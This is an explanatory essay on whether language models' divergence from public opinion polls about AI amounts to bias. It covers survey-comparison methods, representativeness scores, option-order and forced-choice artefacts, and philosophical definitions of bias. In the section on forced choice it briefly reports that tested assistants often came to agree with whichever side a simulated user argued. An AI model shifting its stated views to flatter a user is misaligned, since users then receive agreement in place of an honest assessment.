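# Why a language model that disagrees with the public about AI is not necessarily biased

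## How are a model's views on AI compared with a poll?

Opinion polls about artificial intelligence are now routine, and researchers have begun to put the same questions to AI systems to see whether they answer as people do. Often they do not. In some tests the systems rate the prospects of advanced AI more favourably than the public does, and in others they rate particular uses of it less favourably. A measured difference of this kind is called a divergence, a term that does not imply that either set of answers is wrong. Many researchers who find a divergence call it bias, and to judge whether they are right, one has to know how they measured it.

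The systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first pre-train the model on a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. This gives a base model, which continues a text the way such texts usually continue. Developers then train it further on human feedback. People write sample answers or rate competing ones, and the training makes the kind of answer they prefer more probable. Both stages affect how the model answers a contested question. Pre-training brings in the views of the people who wrote the text, in whatever proportions they wrote it, and the later training brings in the raters' preferences and the instructions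 the company gave them.

In this field, a model's "opinion" is only the answer it tends to give. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which set the pattern for these comparisons, uses the word for brevity and does not credit models with opinions of their own. Kauk (2026) likewise writes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that "model outputs are not beliefs". The answer to the same question can also depend on which model is asked and what role the user assigns to it, as CivAI's online demonstration *AI Opinions* shows.

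### From a survey question to a score

A comparison starts with a question that pollsters have already asked the public. For example, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 US adults. A chart from that survey, *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026), shows answers about the impact of AI over the next 20 years. The options run from very positive to very negative, with "equally positive and negative" in between, which drew from 23% to 32% of respondents. The public baseline is the share of respondents choosing each option, after the pollster weights the answers to correct for groups that the sample over- or under-counts.

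The researcher then gives the model the same question as text, with a letter in front of each option. To learn the model's default answer, the researcher includes nothing else in the prompt. To learn how well the model can imitate a group, the researcher also describes a person, such as a Democrat or a schoolteacher, and asks the model to answer as that person would. Readers easily confuse the two kinds of results.

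A poll shows how a population's answers are spread across the options, but a single reply from a model shows only one choice, so researchers need a spread of answers from the model too. Santurkar and colleagues get it from the probabilities the model assigns to the next token. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.06 to the letter A, 0.18 to B, 0.24 to C and 0.12 to D, with the remaining 0.40 spread over tokens that don't match any option. Dividing each letter's probability by their total of 0.60 gives 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. If a company does not expose these probabilities, researchers can ask the question several times and tally or average the replies. Kauk, for example, ran every query five times.

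There remains the distance between the two distributions. Many standard measures ignore the order of the options. If every person in a poll answered "a great deal", such a measure would put a model that always answers "a fair amount" exactly as far from the public as a model that always answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the 1-Wasserstein distance. Picture each distribution as piles of earth standing on numbered spots, one for each option. The distance is the least work that turns one set of piles into the other, where work means the share of earth moved times the number of spots it travels. With N options the distance cannot exceed N − 1, the value it takes when all the people choose one end of the scale and the model always chooses the other. Dividing by N − 1, subtracting from one and averaging over all the questions Q gives the representativeness of a model:

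$$R = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{WD\big(D_{\text{model}}(q),\, D_{\text{public}}(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

A score of 1 means the two distributions match on every question, and 0 means they are as far apart as the scale allows. Refusals have no place on an ordered scale, so the authors leave them out of the formula and compare them separately.

An invented question, "How much do you worry about the effects of AI?", serves as an example here, with four options and the model distribution from above. For ordered options, the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the poll's is the sum of the gaps between their running totals.

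| Answer | Public | Model | Public, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 0.30 |
| A fair amount | 30% | 30% | 70% | 40% | 0.30 |
| Not too much | 20% | 40% | 90% | 80% | 0.10 |
| Not at all | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

The gaps add up to 0.70. We get the same total by moving 20% of the distribution two places, from "a great deal" to "not too much", and 10% three places, from "a great deal" to "not at all", then adding up each share times the number of places it moves. With four options, N − 1 is 3, so the score for this question is 1 − 0.70/3, or about 0.77.

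The representativeness score measures the size of a divergence but not its direction. A model that answers "a great deal" 80% of the time, and "a fair amount" and "not too much" 10% of the time each, scores 0.77, the same as the model in the example, although its answers express more worry than the public's and the original model's express less. The score can also reflect a divergence that a comparison of averages would miss. If the options count as 1 to 4, the public's average is 2.0, and so is the average of a model that always answers "a fair amount". That model's representativeness score is 0.73, lower than either of the others, because people disagree among themselves and the model never varies.

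### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built their dataset, OpinionQA, from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel, the standing panel that also supplied the 2026 figures above. It holds 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns and religion to privacy and automation, along with the answers of the US public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. In a policy brief on the work, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes these models as early versions, such as the GPT-3 family (Stanford HAI, 2023).

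Each of the 60 groups, even the least typical, resembled the population as a whole more closely than any of the nine models did. Most of the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Further training on human feedback, which developers use to bring models closer to what people want, tended to make the match worse. It also changed which people the answers resembled. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people on lower incomes, while the answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to those of liberals, the well educated and the well paid. OpenAI's small base model ada scored 0.81 for similarity to very conservative respondents and 0.80 for similarity to liberals, while text-davinci-003, the most recent OpenAI model tested, scored 0.66 and 0.72.

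Both of those last scores are low because text-davinci-003, like the invented model that never varies, gives nearly the same answer every time. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which is higher than any large group of Democrats would give him. So part of the distance OpinionQA measures between the model and the public comes from the model's lack of variation. Someone who compared only the most common answers would have concluded that the model represented Democrats well.

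*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which introduced OpinionQA, describes it as a probe and warns against treating it as a benchmark for developers to maximize, since exactly matching the opinions of the US population "may not be desirable either". Later users have not always heeded this warning, and the method spread quickly. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, lists comparisons with the General Social Survey, the European Social Survey, the Canadian Election Study and a survey of Russian elites, and finds a persistent mismatch between model outputs and human opinion.

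### Seven models and 337 people on general AI

OpinionQA covers AI as one topic among many. *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa, 2025) introduces 39 questions, all about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could learn and apply knowledge across all domains as people can. The questions cover excitement, trust and safety, expected effects on healthcare, jobs, privacy, inequality and loneliness, the chance that AGI comes to dominate, and the respondent's willingness to use it. Each is answered on a five-point scale, where a higher score means a more favourable view.

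The researchers gave the survey to seven models on three consecutive days, and the last session ran past midnight on 31 December 2023. In January and February 2024, they ran it online with 134 and 132 people in two Serbian university networks and 71 in an international community of futurists.

| Respondents | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 4.12 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (Mistral AI) | 4.11 |
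| Llama-2-70B-Chat (Meta) | 3.96 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (OpenAI) | 3.78 |
| PPLX-70B-Chat (Perplexity) | 3.55 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct (Mistral AI) | 3.52 |
| Bard (Google) | 3.32 |
| Futurist community, 71 people | 3.09 |
| University network, 134 people | 3.07 |
| University network, 132 people | 2.75 |

The models average 3.77 and the people 2.97, just below the neutral point of 3. Even the least favourable model scores above the most favourable group of people, so the direction of the gap is clearer than its size. The highest- and lowest-scoring models are 0.80 apart, as far as the average model is from the average person. Repeating the survey over three days changed PPLX-70B's total by 16 points out of a possible 195, or about 0.4 on the five-point scale, which is half the gap between models and people. The totals for two other models changed by only 2 points.

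The human side of the comparison is weaker still. The 337 participants were mostly young and mostly Serbian, and are not a sample of any country's population. The most common age group in both university networks was 18 to 24, and most of the futurists held a doctorate or higher degree. The average of 2.97 gives each group equal weight, so one futurist counts for almost twice as much as one member of a university network. The models also answered in English, while Bojić and colleagues translated the survey into Serbian for the human sample. Since they compare averages, their result shows that the seven models gave more optimistic answers about AGI than these participants did on average, but not whether the models reproduce the disagreement among people.

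The researchers suggest training data, fine-tuning and commercial interest as possible causes. To support the commercial explanation, they note that GPT-4 comes from a company whose declared mission concerns AGI and that the openly released Mixtral scored low. But their figures fit this explanation badly. Mistral-7B, an open model from the same company as Mixtral, scored within 0.01 of GPT-4, and a Google model scored lowest, though Google also had AGI ambitions.

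### Comparisons from 2026

Developers have long since replaced all seven models. Three newer studies test more recent models on attitudes to AI, but none compares a model's default answers with those of a representative sample of the general public.

Of the studies of models, Kauk's comes closest to this comparison. In November 2026 he asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. He took the wording from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, so the baseline is expert opinion from three years earlier. The median answer was 10% for the models and 5% for the researchers. The researchers had the higher mean, 16.2% compared with 10.2%, because a minority of them gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70%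 for the researchers. Whether the models gave higher estimates than the researchers therefore depends on whether one uses the median or the mean. The clearest difference between the two groups is that the models' answers varied much less.

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) compared four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with a 2024 Eurobarometer survey on AI and work from all 27 EU countries. The models received the profiles of more than 10,000 real respondents and answered as each person might. On general attitudes to AI, three of the four averaged within 0.07 of the real respondents on a four-point scale. On specific workplace uses, such as recruitment, monitoring and automated dismissal, all four were less favourable than the real respondents, by between 0.26 and 0.69. On AGI, by contrast, models were more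 optimistic than the public. Because the models in this study were playing assigned people, the figures measure how well they imitate respondents rather than their default views, but they do show that the direction of the gap can change with the question.

*Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2026) has the best human data of all, an OECD survey of 278,383 teachers. The researchers told four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, to answer as a schoolteacher. Every model overstated the benefits that teachers see in AI for education, and most also overstated the risks. Those that overstated both gave a combination of high benefit and high risk that was not found among any country's teachers. A single scale from optimist to pessimist would have hidden this difference. The study treated "I don't know" as missing data,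 so its baseline describes only teachers who had a view.

The studies differ in design and findings, but they use similar words for the gap between models and the public. Tao and colleagues write of "systematic bias" towards high perceived benefits. Bojić and colleagues call the optimism of their seven models "subtle biases" that might make the public complacent. They propose a benchmark for regulators that would rate every model's alignment with human values, both in general and country by country. The reasoning is that a model is biased because it differs from the public. That follows only if the difference comes from the model rather than from how researchers put the question, and only if the model ought to have given the public's answer.

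## Could the gap come from how the questions are asked?

Researchers measure the gap by comparing a poll with a set of model answers, and how they ask the questions can change either one. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of US adults told Pew that AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 9% said the reverse. Less than five months earlier, the AI governance nonprofit Fathom had found 40% excited, 23% concerned and 35% both, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*. A model that gave mildly excited answers would seem far too optimistic compared with Pew's results but ordinary compared with Fathom's.

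### Why polls about AI disagree

| US survey, 2026 | People | Answers offered | Positive | Middle or both | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, 29 Jan to 4 Feb | 2,036 | excited, concerned, both | 40% | 35% | 23% |
| Annenberg, Feb to March | 1,330 | very positive to very negative | 17% | 32% | 42% |
| Quinnipiac, 19 to 23 March | 1,397 | more good, more harm | 34% | not given | 55% |
| Pew, 22 to 28 June | 3,488 | more excited, more concerned, middle answer | 9% | 37% | 52% |

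Timing explains little of this spread, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) polled within weeks of Fathom and got a clearly negative result. Differences in wording explain more. Pew offers a middle answer, which lowers both the positive and negative shares. Quinnipiac asks whether people expect AI to do more good or harm, and someone can expect more good and still feel uneasy about AI. All five surveys in Roser's comparison, including the Quinnipiac and Pew polls, found more negative than positive answers, so it is much clearer that American opinion leans negative than by how much.

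*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of wording within a single sample, so differences in date or respondents cannot explain it. Of the 2,519 respondents, 45.4% agreed that AI in science and technology will make life better for the average person, and 34.9% agreed that it will make life worse. But 48.6% called AI mostly or very risky for society, and only 25.5% called it mostly or very beneficial. The public looks mildly hopeful or distinctly worried depending on which pair of figures a researcher uses as the baseline.

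Poll results also depend on who answers. Roser left out polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3% agreed. Fathom surveyed people online, and the Axios article does not state how Fathom found them.

We can estimate the effect for one British survey. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 adults to place themselves on a slider from 0 (AI chatbots will create more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms). The mean was 56.7 and the median 60. They recruited respondents through Prolific, whose members volunteer for online studies, and matched the sample to the UK population by age, gender and region, but not by chatbot use. About 68% of the sample used chatbots at least weekly, compared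 with 35% in an Ipsos study for the BBC, and these regular users scored almost 19 points higher than other respondents with similar characteristics. If we cut their share to the Ipsos figure and change nothing else, the mean falls by about 6 points, from mildly favourable to roughly the midpoint of the scale.

### People without an opinion

Polls also differ in whether they let people say that they don't know. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel about the pace of AI development. Labow (2026) gives a margin of error of 2.9 points in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report the full split in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, and we can compare it with the February figures from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*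 (2026).

| Pace of AI | AP-NORC, September | Pew, February |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 64% | 63% |
| About right | 27% | 19% |
| Too slow | 8% | 2% |
| Not sure | none reported | 16% |

The AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, so the poll probably did not offer "not sure" as an answer. Almost the same share of people answered "too fast" in both polls. People who would have told Pew they were unsure seem to have mostly told AP-NORC that the pace was about right or too slow, although the polls were also seven months apart and worded differently.

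How researchers treat unsure respondents affects a model's score. If a researcher drops them from Pew's poll, as Tao and colleagues dropped teachers who answered "I don't know", 75% of the remaining respondents say "too fast". Under the representativeness formula, a model that always answers "too fast" scores 0.86 against that baseline and 0.78 against AP-NORC's, even though the two polls differ by only one point on that answer.

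In the 1960s, the American political scientist Philip Converse studied a panel of people who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions many of them switched sides between interviews, yet their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had really been changing their minds, the changes should have built up over time, making the 1956 answers a worse guide to 1960 than to 1958. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and that most of the others had none and made up an answer on the spot, almost at random. He called these answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen and other later critics blamed much of the instability on vague questions instead. On either account, a single poll can't show whether an answer was considered or improvised.

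People are likely to give such answers about AI, because many have little experience of it. On the Annenberg question in the first table, 23% of people who do not use AI chose "not sure", compared with 5% of heavy users. Without that option, many of those non-users would probably have picked another answer, and a researcher would have counted it as public opinion. Support for international cooperation on AI among Fathom's respondents also fell from 47% to 34% when the question specified that the US would cede control. Some of them may never have had a settled view, though others may have had one and objected to ceding control.

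### What the answer format does to a model

Pollsters have long known that the order of the options influences people's answers, and they guard against it. For example, AP-NORC (2026) reversed the options for half the sample in a July poll on the direction of the country. Models are often far more sensitive to the order of the options than people are.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 43 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey about topics such as health insurance and employment. The models, especially the smallest ones, tended to pick whichever answer was labeled A. To correct for this, the researchers asked each question with its answers in many different orders, using every possible order where practical, and averaged the results. Averaging spreads any preference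 for a letter evenly over the answers, leaving only preferences for their content. The models showed very little preference of that kind, and their adjusted responses were on average no closer to those of the US population than to a uniform distribution, in which every answer gets the same share.

If a model's answers are close to uniform, it will appear to best represent the groups whose members are most evenly split, whatever text it learned from. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this also explained results from other surveys used in earlier research. Their result has two limits. A model has no health insurance or job, so it has little basis for choosing one answer over another on a census question, but it might have one on a question about AI policy. And among models with more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), further training tended to bring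 the answers closer to the census.

The order of the answer options still seems to matter, especially in small models. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average response of Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) by about a fifth of the scale. On a five-point scale that is 0.8 points, as large as the gap that Bojić and colleagues measured between models and people. Their models were mostly much larger, so the comparison shows only how big the effect can get. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) covers a model with 27 billion parameters on questions about social bias. Moving the options changed the overall share of "unknown" answers by only 0.2 percentage points, but 7.8% of the questions flipped between an answer and "unknown". Option order can therefore distort the result for a single question, such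 as whether AI is developing too fast, even when the average over hundreds of questions is reliable.

Yes/no questions bring a further problem, because people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. Survey researchers call this acquiescence and put it at around 10%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the same habit in five models by rephrasing questions about legal texts. Given two neutral options, GPT-4o chose the first for 2,129 of 3,394 English items. When Braun turned that first option into a yes/no question, it answered "yes" for only 1,249. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant that they agreed. So in English these models leaned towards the word "no" rather than towards disagreement, while German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

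On questions about AI, a lean toward "no" could make the same model look like an optimist or a pessimist, depending on the wording. If the statement is that AI will make life worse, people's tendency to agree with statements adds to the public's apparent worry, while the model's "no" looks like optimism. If the statement is that AI will make life better, both effects reverse. Current models still have such leanings, though *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some lean strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no".

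In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave leading models 48 proposals on which Swiss citizens had voted. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three. It rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where yes was the conservative one, so its answers are poor evidence of whether it leans left or right. The results across models also depended on the format. On a policy questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties, but on the actual proposals most of them agreed more with centre and centre-right parties.

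### An assistant made to choose

Developers train many assistants not to take sides on contested questions. A multiple-choice survey makes them pick an answer anyway. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* that researchers then record that answer as the model's preference.

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a researcher gives an assistant the AP-NORC question, with A for "too fast", B for "about right" and C for "too slow". If allowed to answer freely, the assistant would nearly always set out the arguments on each side, so the probability that its next token is one of the three letters is only 0.03 (0.003 for A, 0.024 for B and 0.003 for C). The researcher discards the other 0.97 and rescales the rest to 10%, 80% and 10%. The researcher then publishes the result that the model considers the pace about right,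 while most of the public finds it too fast, and gives the model a representativeness score of 0.72.

Suppose the 80% comes entirely from a habit of choosing B. Reversing the three options would not reveal this, because the answer at B would stay at B. If the researcher instead moves each answer through all three positions and averages the results, each answer gets a third, and the apparent opinion disappears. But the score doesn't change, because an even split also gets 0.72 against the AP-NORC figures.

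Real models behave differently when researchers don't force them to pick an answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed this for a popular political quiz, and found that the answers also depended on how they forced the models to choose. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, had a small Llama model from 2024 complete 84 open-ended sentences, many on contested issues, and got balanced text throughout. She argues that a forced-choice test can't distinguish a model with liberal leanings from one whose default picks happen to match liberal answers.

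Forcing a model to choose does not always distort the result, though. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports that adding a neutral option rarely moved a model's preferences by more than five points. Free text also does not make every model look neutral. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which covers 107 issues from the Swedish election, GPT's texts were mostly neutral on 77 issues, while most of Grok's supported the proposition outright on 50. Conversation can distort results too. When Nogueira and colleagues had a simulated user argue one side for five turns, the 13 assistants they tested often ended up agreeing with the user, whichever side the user took.

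Refusals can cause problems even when researchers notice them. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer on 98% of Barmettler's proposals when he gave it a short German summary, but only 13% when he gave it the full official text. On the questionnaire, he excluded models that refused too often and scored the remaining missing answers as the midpoint of the scale. Scoring refusals this way can make a model look moderate, so he repeated the analysis with other values and got the same result.

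### Checks that a gap should survive

Before anyone asks whether a divergence is bias, it should hold up under a few changes to the method:

- The model gets the poll's own wording and options, including "not sure" if people had it, and the researcher treats missing answers the same way on both sides.
- Every answer appears in every position. A question that asks for a number, as Kauk's did about the risk of extinction, avoids this problem because there are no letters to favour.
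- The scale has enough steps. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in three small models, two-point scales made the match with human answers much worse, while results were fairly stable from four points up.
- The gap keeps its direction when the statement is turned round, so that a model which rejects "AI will make life worse" also accepts "AI will make life better".
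- The same lean appears in free text, and the researcher reports how often the model declined to answer.
- The model answers in the language of the poll. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98% of Barmettler's proposals, but Mistral's model did so on only half.
- The gap is larger than the distance between good polls on the same subject. A model that puts 25% on the favourable answer is well above Pew's 9% and well below Quinnipiac's 34%, and until someone explains why those two polls differ, it has no clear gap with the public at all.

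## Biased compared with what?

If a gap passes these checks, the model's answers really differ from the public's. Anyone who calls that difference bias is also claiming that the model's answers depart from what they should be, and no one can test that claim without first saying what they should be. The same difficulty arises in studies of political opinion in language models. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), which proposes a measure of political bias, notes that the field still lacks a general definition of the term.

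### Bias as a departure from a standard

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) blame much of the confusion about biased algorithms on the word "bias", which some people use as a description and others as an accusation. They define bias as deviation from a standard. An estimate that deviates from the true figure for a population has a statistical bias, a judgment that deviates from a moral norm has a moral bias, and a decision that deviates from the law has a legal bias.

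The same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. When Danks and London wrote their paper, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the US and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are statistically biased relative to the population. The percentages alone can't show whether either is morally biased, because that depends on how jobs ought to be distributed and on what keeps men or women out.

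The standard for bias often depends on what a system is for. Suppose developers train a self-driving car only in Pittsburgh, and it learns the city's driving customs perfectly. The car has no statistical bias if it is meant for Pittsburgh, but it does if it is meant for the whole United States, because it treats local customs as general ones. Likewise, a language model's answer about AI can be a good prediction of what Americans will tell a pollster but bad advice for someone choosing a career.

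In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly describes bias as "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". The word "systematic" excludes random mistakes. A judge who occasionally convicts an innocent person because the evidence was poor is not biased for that reason, but a judge who presumes that defendants of one race are guilty is. The norm depends on a person's role. A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) retells Kelly's example of Frieda, who is convinced before a trial that the defendant is guilty. This makes her biased if she is the judge, but not if she is a witness who saw the crime.

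On Danks and London's definition, any model whose answers differ from the public's has a statistical bias relative to the public, which may be harmless. Kelly considers a bias objectionable only if it departs from a norm that people really ought to follow, and a statistical average is not such a norm. On Kelly's account, then, the model's difference from the public is objectionable only if the model ought to answer as the public does.

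Critics reply that some systematic departures from a norm are not biases. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule and so always penalizes the wrong player in a certain kind of collision. He is incompetent, but few people would call him biased, because he does this equally to both teams. Kelly admits that such cases are awkward and says he is offering a clearer working concept, without claiming to capture every ordinary use of the word. Similarly, a language model is inaccurate if it gets the release dates of AI systems wrong at random, and biased if its errors always flatter the same company. If its dates are always a month late, whichever company made the system, it resembles the referee. A charge of bias must therefore name a standard and show a systematic departure from it, though that may not always be enough.

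*Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) gives a rival account that defines bias without reference to norms. On this account, a bias is whatever leads a person or a program to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above, which usually helps people judge correctly whether a shaded circle is a bump or a hollow. Machine-learning programs also need such assumptions to generalize from their training examples to new cases. Every language model is therefore biased in this sense, including one that agrees with the public about everything, so calling a model biased in this sense does not distinguish it from models whose views on AI are sound. Johnson accepts that a further theory is needed to separate good biases from bad ones.

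### What takes the place of the true value?

Statisticians have a precise definition of bias:

$$\text{bias} = E[\text{estimate}] - \text{true value}$$

Here E is the expected value, the average that the estimates would approach if someone repeated the measurement many times. NIST's *Measurement Process Characterization*, a handbook from the US government's measurement institute, defines measurement bias the same way and treats the scatter between repeated readings separately, as variability. Suppose a kitchen scale shows 101, 103 and 102 grams for a 100-gram weight. The average is 102 grams, so the estimated bias is 2 grams. Someone who didn't know the true weight could see that the readings vary by about a gram, but could not work out the bias.

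When researchers compare a model's opinions with a poll, the estimate is the model's average answer over repeated runs and different orders of the options. They usually treat the poll result as the true value, which is correct if the model's task was to predict the poll. Tao and colleagues told their models to answer as schoolteachers, so the models should have matched real teachers' answers, and the researchers can fairly call the gap "systematic bias". Bojić and colleagues did not ask their models to guess what the human participants would say, so the participants' average is not the true value of anything the models were estimating.

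### Splitting the gap

Let M be the percentage of a model's answers that choose some option, P the percentage of the public that chooses it, and S the percentage that the standard calls for. Subtracting S and adding it back changes nothing, so

$$M - P = (M - S) + (S - P)$$

The first bracket is the model's bias by that standard. The second is the distance from the public to the standard, which doesn't depend on the model. Comparing the model with a poll measures only the left-hand side.

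Suppose a poll asks a factual question, such as whether a language model works by looking up its answers in a database. Many people believe it does, but it does not, so the correct percentage for "yes" is 0. If 40% of the public say yes and a model never does (both figures are invented), the gap is 0 − 40 = −40 points, all of it due to the public's error. Now suppose a second model says yes 40% of the time. Its gap with the public is zero because it is wrong as often as the public, so its error contributes +40 points and the public's contributes −40. A researcher who measured bias by this gap would prefer the second model, even though the first is always right.

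**A forecast.** In a survey that Pew Research Center published in 2025, 17% of US adults and 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Suppose a model gives that answer 80% of the time. Its gap with the public is 63 points. With the experts as the standard, the split is

$$63 = (80 - 56) + (56 - 17) = 24 + 39$$

Measured against the experts, the model is too optimistic by 24 points, and the other 39 points are the gap between the experts and the public. This matters only if the experts are the right standard. Engineers do sometimes use a consensus in place of the true value. ASTM (2004), an organization that sets technical standards, measures bias from an "accepted reference value", which can be the consensus of a scientific or engineering group. But ASTM says this consensus should rest on collaborative experiments. No one can run an experiment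 on the next 20 years, and 56% agreement among the experts is hardly a consensus.

The choice of standard can even reverse the direction of the model's bias:

| Standard | S | Model's bias (M − S) | Public's distance (S − P) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 17% | +63 | 0 | 63 |
| AI experts | 56% | +24 | +39 | 63 |
| The outcome, if the effect is positive | 100% | −20 | +83 | 63 |
| The outcome, if it is not | 0% | +80 | −17 | 63 |

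Depending on the row, the same model is much too optimistic, somewhat too optimistic or slightly too pessimistic. The table also illustrates what Kelly calls the perspectival character of bias, meaning that people who disagree about a subject tend to see each other as biased, even when they are equally informed and rational. Two people can reach opposite conclusions about the model without either making an arithmetic mistake. Someone who is certain that AI will do good uses the third row and finds the model slightly too pessimistic and the public extremely so, while someone who is certain of the opposite uses the fourth row and finds the model much too optimistic.

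The last two rows judge a forecast by what eventually happens, which can be unfair to the forecaster. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people who once believed the sun goes round the earth were following the evidence they had. They were wrong without being biased. If that is right, a forecast should be judged by what the evidence supported at the time, and expert opinion is an attractive substitute for that standard because experts know more of the evidence. Even so, the answer to the Pew question depends on values as well as facts, since people can agree about what AI will do and disagree about whether that is positive.

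**A question of value.** Suppose a poll asks whether it is wrong to have an AI write the eulogy for a friend, and everyone involved agrees on what the AI would write and who would know. In an invented result, 60% of the public say it is wrong, and the model says so 20% of the time. The identity gives

$$-40 = (20 - S) + (S - 60)$$

This is true for every value of S, so it can't be used to find the model's bias. For someone who thinks the practice is wrong, S is 100 and the model's bias is −80, while for someone who thinks it is fine, S is 0 and the bias is +20. More interviews would make the 60% more precise but would not help anyone find S. Some philosophers believe moral questions have true answers, but they disagree about what those answers are, and the split remains undefined until there is an agreed standard. Measurement engineers face the same limit. ISO (1994), the international standards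 organization, says its method for estimating bias can be used only where an accepted reference value can be established.

The identity works for percentages and averages, which have a direction. It does not work for the Wasserstein distance behind the representativeness score, because distances are never negative and so cannot cancel out. Distances obey an inequality instead:

$$WD(M,P) \le WD(M,S) + WD(S,P)$$

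Here the letters stand for whole distributions of answers. The inequality gives a minimum distance between the model and the standard. In the example from the first section, the model was 0.70 from the public. If the public were 0.30 from the standard, the model would be at least 0.40 from the standard. A large gap between a model and the public is therefore good evidence against the model when there is independent reason to think the public is close to the standard.

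### One answer and six standards

Suppose a translator asks a chatbot whether AI will be good for people like her. It replies that AI will probably be good for the country, since most AI experts expect a positive effect. At least six standards could apply to this reply.

| Standard | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Is the answer correct? | Correct about the experts in Pew's survey; no one can check the forecast yet |
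| Expert judgment | Do people who know the subject agree? | Passes, with 56% |
| Informed opinion | Would the public agree if it knew the relevant facts? | Unknown until someone measures it |
| Equal treatment | Does the model treat both sides alike? | Fails, because it leaves out the experts who disagree |
| Representation | Do the model's answers match the population's? | Fails if the model always replies like this, since only 17% of adults agree |
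| The user's interests | Does the answer help this person? | Fails, because she learns nothing about translators |

One person could call this reply biased and another call it unbiased without disagreeing about any fact, because the first compares it with public opinion and the second with expert judgment. Changing the reply to satisfy one standard may make it worse by the other. If the developers trained the model to say "positive" only 17% of the time, it would match the public but fall 39 points below the experts.

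Danks and London describe conflicts like this in other systems. Developers of a program that allocates healthcare might deliberately train it on data that don't match the present population, accepting a statistical bias so that the program doesn't perpetuate an unjust pattern. In other cases, the law forbids a program to use information that would make its predictions more accurate, so the developers have to violate either the legal standard or the statistical one. Danks and London conclude that "unbiased" no longer has a clear meaning in such cases, because no system can meet every standard at once.

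The standard of equal treatment is easy to misread. It resembles what Kelly calls symmetry, the requirement to treat cases alike when they are alike in the respects that matter. A judge who convicts when the evidence is overwhelming and acquits when it is weak still treats defendants equally, because the strength of the evidence should affect the verdict. Likewise, a model can accept a well-supported claim about AI and reject a poorly supported one without favouring a side.

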